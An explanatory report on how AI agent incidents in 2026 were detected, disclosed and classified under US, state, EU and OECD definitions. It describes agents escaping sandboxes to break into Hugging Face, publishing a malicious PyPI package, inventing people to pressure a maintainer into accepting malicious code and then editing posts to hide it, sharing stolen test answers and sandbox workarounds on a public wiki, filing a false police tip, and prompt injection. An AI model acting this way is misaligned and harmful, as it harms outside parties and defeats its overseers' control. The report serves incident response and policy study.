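# Reporting Sandbox Escapes and Unexpected Tool Use by AI Agents

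## What can go wrong in an agent's run, and who is involved

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and takes actions through tools, such as opening files, running programs and sending requests over a network, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Developers test agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything outside it, but this does not always work. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of a security company counted roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of the cases reached an outside party.

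When an agent escapes its sandbox or uses a tool unexpectedly, someone who knows part of what happened has to report it to someone who needs to know. The sender has to work out what kind of event it was and whose logs contain the missing details.

### One test run, from prompt to log

In a hypothetical test, a model developer hires an evaluation contractor to measure how well its new model repairs software. The contractor rents a machine from a cloud host and installs a small invoicing program that gives wrong totals for orders in foreign currency. To make the machine a sandbox, the contractor blocks every network route except the one to a real outside company's server, where the program looks up exchange rates.

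The program's settings file holds a key for the rate service. The key is a credential, which is data that proves the holder may use a service. The contractor wants the agent only to read rates, but the rate company issues just one kind of key, which also lets the holder submit corrections to the published rates.

The harness is the software between the model and the machine. It gives the model tools, passes it results and records what it does. (OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* defines the harness more widely, as "the full contract around the model", which includes the instructions.) The run starts when the harness sends the model a block of text containing standing instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, in this case to list the files in a folder.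 The model cannot open the folder itself, so the harness carries out the request in the sandbox, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The model then makes another request. Forty turns later, the agent has read the program, fetched a rate with the key, changed two lines and run the program's tests, and it finishes by reporting that the totals are now right.

The harness saves the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results of a run in order. Engineers call this record the trajectory, or sometimes the transcript or trace. In its engineering guidance, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent can write at the end of its transcript that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so anyone investigating an incident needs both the trajectory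 and the outcome.

One input and one output may be enough to explain a chatbot's failure. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry. They argue that an agent's failure builds up over many steps, so a report should describe the whole path. They want the report to list the tools the agent could use separately from the tools it did use, because the two lists often differ. They also want it to record the identity behind each tool call, showing whether the agent acted with a user's permissions or its own. In the invented run, the agent acted with the contractor's key, which the rate company knows only as a customer number.

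A trajectory is an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate record of a run, though. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the reasoning text does not always match the process that produced the action. Many agents also contain several models or call on other agents, and someone has to save the inputs and outputs of each. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did.

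### Four events that look alike from outside

Suppose the rate company discovers from its log that somebody changed its published rate for the Norwegian krone at 02:14, using a valid key, from a machine at a cloud host. At least four different events could have produced that log entry.

It could be a **sandbox escape**, in which an agent reaches systems or networks that its sandbox should have closed off. Say the contractor had blocked every route and supplied a saved copy of the rates instead. The copy lacks the krone and the tests keep failing. The agent gets past the barrier, reaches the live server and enters a krone rate that makes the totals match. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives this kind of account of its July 2026 incident, writing that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet".

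An **out-of-scope action** can happen without the agent breaking through a barrier. In the original set-up, with one open route and a working key, suppose the agent fails to find the fault in the program and submits a false correction to the krone rate so that the tests pass. Every request uses a route that the contractor opened, so no network alarm would go off. The action is wrong only because it exceeds the limits of the task. If the contractor never wrote down that the key was for reading, the contractor and the developer can argue for weeks about whether there was an incident.

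A **sandbox can also be left open by mistake**. The contractor thinks the machine has no outside connection, and the prompt tells the agent so, but somebody got a setting wrong. The agent finds a server with the rate company's name on it, treats it as part of the exercise and changes the rate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three real cases. They occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on the network and fetch a hidden piece of text. Anthropic contrasts the "open path" its models took with OpenAI's escape, and considers its own cases closer to a failure of harness and operations than to a failure of the model. It also concedes that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. This is fair, because in one of the three cases the model recognised in its reasoning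 that the target was real and continued the attack. Recording that case only as a wrong setting would leave out the model's conduct.

Last, an attacker may have steered the agent with **planted instructions**, which security specialists call prompt injection. For example, a stranger adds a line to the invoicing program's public documentation telling any agent that reads it to submit a certain krone rate, and the agent complies. Ezell and colleagues discuss a real flaw of this type, EchoLeak, which let attackers extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by hiding instructions in an email.

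Officials tend to classify planted instructions separately. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups them with attacks on AI systems, apart from events in which an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US guidance of October 2026 similarly counts an action that comes from planted text as "instructed", and so not as the agent's own departure from its task. The executive writing in TechRadar objects that this is a blind spot for the affected companies. He has a point about the initial response, since the krone rate is just as wrong whoever wanted it changed. But the follow-up is different because an attacker can try the same planted text on every other agent that reads the page, and a stronger sandbox at one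 contractor will not stop that.

The rate company cannot tell from its own log which event occurred. An investigator needs the network settings from the time of the run to tell an escape from an open sandbox, the written task and list of permissions to identify an out-of-scope action, and the full text the agent read to find planted instructions. Public databases do not help much either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts 487 records by causal role and places 380 in the group where the agent itself acted. That group would include both escapes and sandboxes left open, so the total does not show how often barriers fail and how often people forget to close them.

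### Who sees which part

Six kinds of party recur in these events. The operator is the organisation running the agent when the event occurs. In the invented test this is the contractor, and in other cases it is the developer or a deployer. The affected party is a person or organisation outside the operator whose systems, data or time the agent's action touched.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it normally lacks |
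|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model version and training history; text going in and out of the model, if it stores it | A contractor's network settings; effects on outside systems |
| Evaluation contractor | Task, harness, sandbox settings, trajectory | How the developer trained the model; logs of outside systems |
| Cloud or sandbox host | Which customer rented the machine; network traffic | The task, the reasoning, and whether anyone authorised the traffic |
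| Deployer (a company that puts an agent to work) | Its users' instructions, the permissions it gave, its own audit logs | The model's internals; often the full trajectory |
| Affected party | Time, network address, credential and change on its own systems | Whether an agent did it, which one, and why |
| Government | What the others send | Most of the above, until it asks |

In the table's krone example, the rate company disables the key and complains to the cloud host, whose address appears in the company's log. The host can identify the customer who rented the machine, but it cannot tell from its traffic whether the activity was a test or an attack. The contractor has the trajectory, but it is one of thousands, and the contractor has no reason to open it until the complaint arrives. The developer could say whether the model has done similar things before, if someone told it about the incident.

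Real cases went much the same way. When agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, its staff reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they still did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI supplied that information five days later. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two disclosures as accounts of one intrusion "from opposite ends". In the cases that Anthropic found, neither side reported anything at first. Neither the developer nor its contractor knew that the machines had internet access, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

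A company that both develops and operates an agent does not necessarily have a complete record of what the agent did. OpenAI ran its own tests, but it says it worked with outside advisers to check its understanding of what its models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's (OpenAI, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a sandbox host, and into a user's account at another service. Affected parties like these may have no contract with the operator and not know whom to ask.

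Some of the record may never exist. Ezell and colleagues note that certain customers have agreements under which the developer stores no inputs or outputs by default, which may make a thorough investigation impossible. Running the test again is a poor substitute because the same agent can behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised that problem and added that ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts can miss both planted instructions and unauthorised agent actions. The affected party's log cannot show the agent's task or reasoning, but it is evidence independent of the agent's own account because the receiving system writes it, as the TechRadar piece brings out.

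Outside investigators can work out what happened only from the evidence that the operator gives them. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the early alert that Axios describes, which came on 27 June and after which on-call staff let the test continue. Anthropic later gave METR broader access for an initial eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and let staff share confidential information. This access is much better, but it also depends on a contract that the investigated company agreed to sign.

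### Three jobs for one report

People want a report to warn those at risk, let others learn from what happened, and establish who is responsible. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the precise goal of incident reporting is still undefined, and list documentation, reproducing the event, and evidence for audits and liability as candidates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws a related division in workshop slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In its scheme, response happens in real time and involves the affected parties, reporting goes one way to an authority within a fixed period, and lessons are shared continuously in all directions.

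A warning must go out quickly and doesn't need to explain the cause. For example, "An automated test changed your krone rate at 02:14; restore the old rate and disable this key" is a complete warning. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens while it was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

Learning takes longer, and it depends on admissions that nobody enjoys writing. For other contractors, the most useful line in the krone report might be "We never checked whether the machine could reach the internet, because each of us thought the other had." The rate company's lawyer would find it useful too, and has a legitimate interest in it, since customers may have paid wrong invoices because of that rate and somebody owes them the difference. But a contractor who expects the sentence to reappear in a claim for damages will be tempted to write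 "a configuration issue" instead, or to hold back the warning as well until counsel has approved every word.

There is some evidence of this pressure. Lawyers writing in National Law Review summarise the US guidance, which asks operators to share timelines and transcripts with affected parties and lessons with the other companies involved. They also advise clients to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep such material from an opponent. This advice is sound for a client but works against sharing. Ezell and colleagues find that developers have poor incentives to publish some of what they learn, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing trade secrets leads to under-reporting.

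Anthropic's disclosure shows that candour is possible without special protection. The company listed checks that both it and its contractor could have made but had not, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. But Anthropic chose its own wording and timing, and began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. A small contractor that depends on two or three large clients would probably have much more to lose by being as candid.

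## How the 2026 incidents were detected and disclosed

In two of the main cases of 2026, a security alarm led the operator to the incident within days. Most of the others went unrecognised for weeks or months, until the operator searched its old transcripts or outsiders found traces on the internet. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted much of that searching.

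### Alarms at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

On 8 July, agents running two OpenAI models escaped the sandbox while OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software. OpenAI writes that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, collected credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

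Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had accessed its data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity by agents inside its network. This activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nobody connected the two. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and warned Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI published an account of the incident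 the next day.

OpenAI had earlier warnings before the alert of 19 July. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a software package server as a message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. The alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff let the test continue, concerned the same server. On 4 July the server failed under the load from the agents, and the next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, reported a flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents were accessing the internet again.

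OpenAI clearly had a working routine for telling a vendor about a flaw in its product, but it seems to have had no comparable routine for agents that leave each other notes and take over a server. The company says its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the notes at the time, and that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now updating its incident plan with a procedure for escalating such behaviour.

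The second alert occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. No agent escaped its sandbox, but in ten runs agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

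In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agent's actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The staff running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. They responded quickly, but the alert came up to three days after the actions it detected. AISI admits that the alert came from its general network monitoring and that it had built nothing to monitor the evaluation in real time. By then, someone outside AISI had publicly challenged the agent's code, and the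 agent had edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A person reviewing code for a volunteer project would have been unlikely to guess that it came from a government test.

Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the publication to 4 August. OpenAI also published its own account of its model's part in the runs, so anyone counting disclosures instead of events could easily count this incident more than once.

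### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

No alarm alerted Anthropic to its incidents, which it found by searching its records. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had found the three incidents in which a sandbox had been open by mistake. It says the earliest dated from April.

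In one incident, the agent attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target in four runs, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another, the agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the third, an agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

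PyPI's automatic defences had removed the package. They had apparently treated it as ordinary malware, since Anthropic still had to tell the registry's team what had happened. Anthropic notified its evaluation contractor, Irregular, and the three affected organisations on 27 July. It published on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of the three.

The July search was fast, but it missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had skipped. It included a January 2026 run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found this fourth incident before METR had read any transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model read the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the same four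 incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to a failure of operations than of the model, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Later experiments weakened that account. When staff edited the record of the PyPI incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It says it made this mistake because it wanted to disclose quickly. Putting speed first was reasonable, because the affected organisations needed to hear about the break-ins in July and could wait for a better account of the model's reasoning.

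Anthropic then extended the search to tests in which the model was supposed to have internet access, and later to less serious conduct. In late September it found more cases, which it published on 9 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that these include models submitting forms they should not have and bypassing restrictions to reach public data. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

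Some of the forms were applications for US visas. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece that gives the most complete dates, cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October 2026, more than 13 months after the first batch.

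The other case that drew attention was a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent came across a website about unsolved killings in Philadelphia and submitted a form claiming to recall a person who matched a description. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the agent's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. The site's spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

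Anthropic's October report names none of the outside bodies, and the company says some of them asked not to be named. The public knows the details of the visa forms and the tip because the State Department and the Philadelphia police disclosed them. This arrangement lets affected parties stay anonymous, but someone who read only the company's report could not have matched these cases to the agencies.

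### The wiki and the Medicare portal

In May, agents found a way to write to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Their task let them read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers to test questions and ways around the limits of their sandbox. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes about 18,000 posts.

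A volunteer moderator was the first to notice the agents' activity. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the moderator saw what looked like spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. Two weeks later the agents began posting much more, making about 13,000 edits in a week. As the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies under names starting with ZZZ.

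The researchers infer when OpenAI found out. According to collusion.wiki, the wiki received visits from 13 network addresses registered to the company, starting on 21 June, in a pattern that looked like people browsing. The agents stopped posting on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. This is good evidence that people at OpenAI were reading the pages, but it does not show whether they told anyone with the authority to warn the wiki's owner. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected* (2026) cites unnamed people who say OpenAI knew for weeks before the researchers published and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face case.

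OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its statement left out when it had learned of the activity (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it considered the episode similar to examples of misaligned behaviour it had already shared, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting behaviour that does not look like a traditional security incident.

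The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI published nothing. It is unknown whether OpenAI emailed a volunteer who was deleting pages by hand, but the lack of a standard would be a poor reason not to. OpenAI promised a reporting framework within weeks. Outside researchers were already searching, and by 9 September they had traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites (Fortune, 2026).

Much less is known about the Australian case, in which an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare data portal. Geo News calls it the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website and says that OpenAI apologised in September. The case ran for 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. It is not known who noticed the hack first, or how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed.

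### The delays compared

"Unknown" in the table means that the accounts named above give no date. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Case | Event | Detection by operator | Notice to affected party | Notice to a government | Publication | Time from first event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | By OpenAI: unknown. By Hugging Face: by 16 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 10 days to OpenAI's publication |
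| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one organisation not yet reached by 30 July) | Unknown | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | Unknown | September | At least 7 months |
| AISI's test runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub: before publication, day unknown | AISI is itself a government body | 4 August | 10 days |
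| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown | 84 days to 10 September |
| DSEwiki (OpenAI) | 24 May to 2 July | Probably by 21 June | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September (researchers); 5 September (OpenAI) | 103 days to the researchers' report |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | August 2025; May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 8 October (State Department) | 9 October | 404 to 434 days for the first batch |
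| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (city police) | 9 October | 83 days |

Google also had an incident in a test of its Gemini model, but these accounts give none of the five dates for it.

The Hugging Face row counts from the break-in, but the agents had escaped the sandbox on 8 July, 12 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, 55 days before that notice, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. It is not known when other affected parties were notified, such as the user whose account the agents used for storage.

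Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the operator detected the incident. The false tip went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for 72 days, and the company then took nine days to tell the police. The earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for about three months, and the affected organisations were sent notices three days after Anthropic found it. A reporting deadline that runs from detection would have shortened the nine-day delay but not the 72 days before it. Detecting the false tip earlier would have required someone to read the transcripts sooner.

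DSEwiki is the exception. If the researchers are right that OpenAI staff first visited the wiki on 21 June, the researchers' report came 75 days later. Faster detection would have done little to help the wiki's moderator if nobody at OpenAI thought the company should tell him what it had found.

OpenAI took only ten days in the Hugging Face case partly because of luck. Agents in other test runs triggered the alert six days after the attack had ended. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and might have made the connection on its own, but it would have had to work out that the server belonged to the attacker and was not another victim.

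Anthropic's cases also show how much detection depends on someone deciding to look. The January incident and the August 2025 visa forms were already in Anthropic's records when OpenAI made its announcement, but no alarm or complaint had led Anthropic to them. A developer that has searched less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to disclose, so a short list of public incidents is weak evidence that its agents behave well.

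### A ledger of public cases

Manifold Security, a vendor, keeps a ledger of 59 public incidents. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure is 70 days. Only about 14 entries (24%) include a full root cause, and about seven (12%) include the exact model.

A security vendor has a commercial interest in a worrying total, and totals vary widely with the definition used, as the gap between the TechRadar count and the Agent Incident Registry shows. The median delay is more informative, and it is of the same order as the delays in the table. It probably understates the problem, though, because the ledger can include only public cases. An incident from last winter that is still unnoticed in a company's transcripts will raise the median only when someone finds and discloses it.

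Few entries name the exact model, in some cases because the developer has not given it a public name. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to an unreleased research model, and one of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal model. An affected organisation can still ask whether the model behind an attack is running anywhere else. OpenAI answered this for the Hugging Face case, writing that it had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July.

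## Deciding whether an event is reportable

OpenAI said it kept silent about the wiki because the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Several official definitions of a reportable event now exist, but they disagree. US federal agencies define it by whether an agent broke the operator's limits, and the EU AI Act defines it by whether serious harm followed. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois also make harm a condition for reporting, except in one clause about models that deceive their developers.

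### What the definitions cover

The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the broadest definition on 16 October 2026, in a document the NSA lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, means AI here. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies wrote them for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

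According to National Law Review, an SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

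This definition applies even if nobody is harmed. The word "implicit" also helps with the krone example, in which the contractor never wrote down that the key was only for reading rates. The agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders, unauthorised payments, and exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, so a sandbox left open by mistake can still lead to a control incident. The vaguest word is "significant". Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs for someone who had only asked it to check prices. That was an unauthorised payment, but few people would report it.

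The state laws set a much higher bar. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically. Any one of these events qualifies:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
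2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the New York bill set the threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage, before the state adopted California's wording.

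Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report such incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models as the working version of these rules. For companies that sign it, the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks, to the list.

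The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event in which any of these could plausibly lead to such harm. Governments borrow from both definitions, but neither requires anyone to report.

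"Harm to property" can be interpreted broadly. In the OECD's monitor of AI news, the entry *Autonomous AI Escapes Sandbox and Launches Cyberattack, Prompting EU Regulatory Response* classes a sandbox escape followed by an attack as an incident because the attack harmed an IT system, which counts as property. An AI system wrote that label, and the OECD says that the monitor does not represent its official views. The entry also wrongly describes the test environment as a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, but its interpretation of "property" is reasonable. A lawyer could dispute the same interpretation under the EU Act, which requires the harm to be serious.

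Ordinary cybersecurity sets a lower threshold for an incident than most of these definitions. NIST's glossary definition of a *security incident* covers any occurrence that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" a system or its information, as well as actual or imminently threatened violations of security or acceptable-use policies. A security team that applied this definition to its own agents would count nearly all of the 2026 cases as incidents without proving harm.

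### Five cases under four definitions

The verdicts in the table are interpretations of the wording, not decisions by any authority. "Reportable" in the US column means that the voluntary practices call for a report.

| Case | US control incident or near miss | State critical safety incident | EU serious incident | OECD incident or hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents escape and break into Hugging Face | Reportable: "uninstructed", "security measures" | Arguable: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable: "serious harm to property"; the Code's cyberattack example points to yes | Incident: "harm to property" |
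| Anthropic agent publishes a malicious package that runs on 15 systems | Reportable: "implicit" policies; human error does not exclude it | Not reportable: no injury, and no deception "against the frontier developer" | Arguable, on the same words as Hugging Face | Incident: "harm to property" |
| Agent in AISI's test invents people to push malicious code; maintainer refuses | Reportable: "significant", "task scope" | Not reportable: the agent deceived an outsider | Not reportable: nothing it "leads to" is on the list | Hazard: "could plausibly lead to" harm |
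| OpenAI agents use DSEwiki as a message board | Reportable: "controls" | Arguable: "deceptive techniques", "catastrophic risk" | Not reportable: no "serious" harm | Arguable: incident if the damage to the wiki is "harm to property", otherwise a hazard |
| Anthropic agent sends police a false murder tip; spam filter catches it | Arguable: "significant" | Not reportable: no injury or deception of the developer | Not reportable: the tip led to no listed harm | Hazard: "could plausibly lead to" harm |

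None of the five cases is clearly reportable under the state laws. In the AISI case, the agent invented several people to wear down a volunteer maintainer. This is the plainest deception of the five, but it doesn't count because the agent aimed it at the maintainer and not at the model's developer. The laws also place the duty to report on developers, and AISI was an outside evaluator. The model in the false tip case, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small and might not reach the laws' computing threshold anyway.

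The EU AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, but OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model it had not released. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which makes it harder to argue that the Act does not apply. The case for reporting would be much weaker for an incident that involved only an internal model.

### Facts that only an investigation can supply

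Arnold and Llerena use the Hugging Face attack to test the state laws. No one was injured and the financial harm was limited, so they set aside the three clauses that require actual harm and go through the deception clause part by part.

The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its evaluation with stolen answers. But they may only have been using every available means to solve the task, and public accounts at the time did not cover whether they had tried to hide what they did. The requirement that the behaviour occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it is easier to meet because, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena find the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to show, because this attack fell far short of one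 that kills 50 people.

All of these conditions must hold, and an operator often cannot assess them without investigating first. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when OpenAI had published only a summary. The agents' notes and the takeover of the package server, which came out later, make it easier to argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI's incident leaders missed the significance of the notes at the time, which supports Arnold and Llerena's objection.

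People disagree on how to recognise deception, which weakens the case for a narrow clause based on it. A defender of the clause could argue that deception is the behaviour that should worry a government most, and that a narrow clause spares developers from reporting every odd result. However, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes, a clause like this determines whether an event is reportable at all before harm occurs. If its meaning is this disputed, a company's lawyer can honestly advise that there is no duty to report.

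There is no agreed test for deception in an agent, and the agent's own words are poor evidence. Anthropic had to withdraw strong claims about its July incidents that it had based on what its models wrote. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, recommends that a report separate observed behaviour from researchers' hypotheses about the agent's intent. For example, one agent in AISI's test edited its earlier posts, apparently to make them look harmless. An investigator can date the edits to the minute but has to infer their purpose, though in this case the inference is probably sound.

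Arnold and Llerena would still treat deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report, but would not require them. They want the law to cover information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or demonstrates safety or security failures. They also want more reporting on models that companies use internally, and would let an agency adjust the categories as it learns. Because existing reports require little more than a date and a short summary, they argue that broader reporting criteria would add little work for companies, and that lawmakers could reserve the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

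This is good advice for legislators, but an operations team would find it harder to apply, because whether an event is "unexpected" depends on what the person on call expected.

### Near misses

Arnold and Llerena observe that if a law requires reports only of mass casualties and massive damage, the government will learn little from them that it would not learn anyway. A near miss is different because often only the operator knows about it. AISI found no real-world harm from its test runs, but Eurasia Review notes that AISI's account exposed weaknesses that other evaluators could look for in their own set-ups. By 1 October AISI had described its own changes, which included more layers of network isolation and real-time monitoring.

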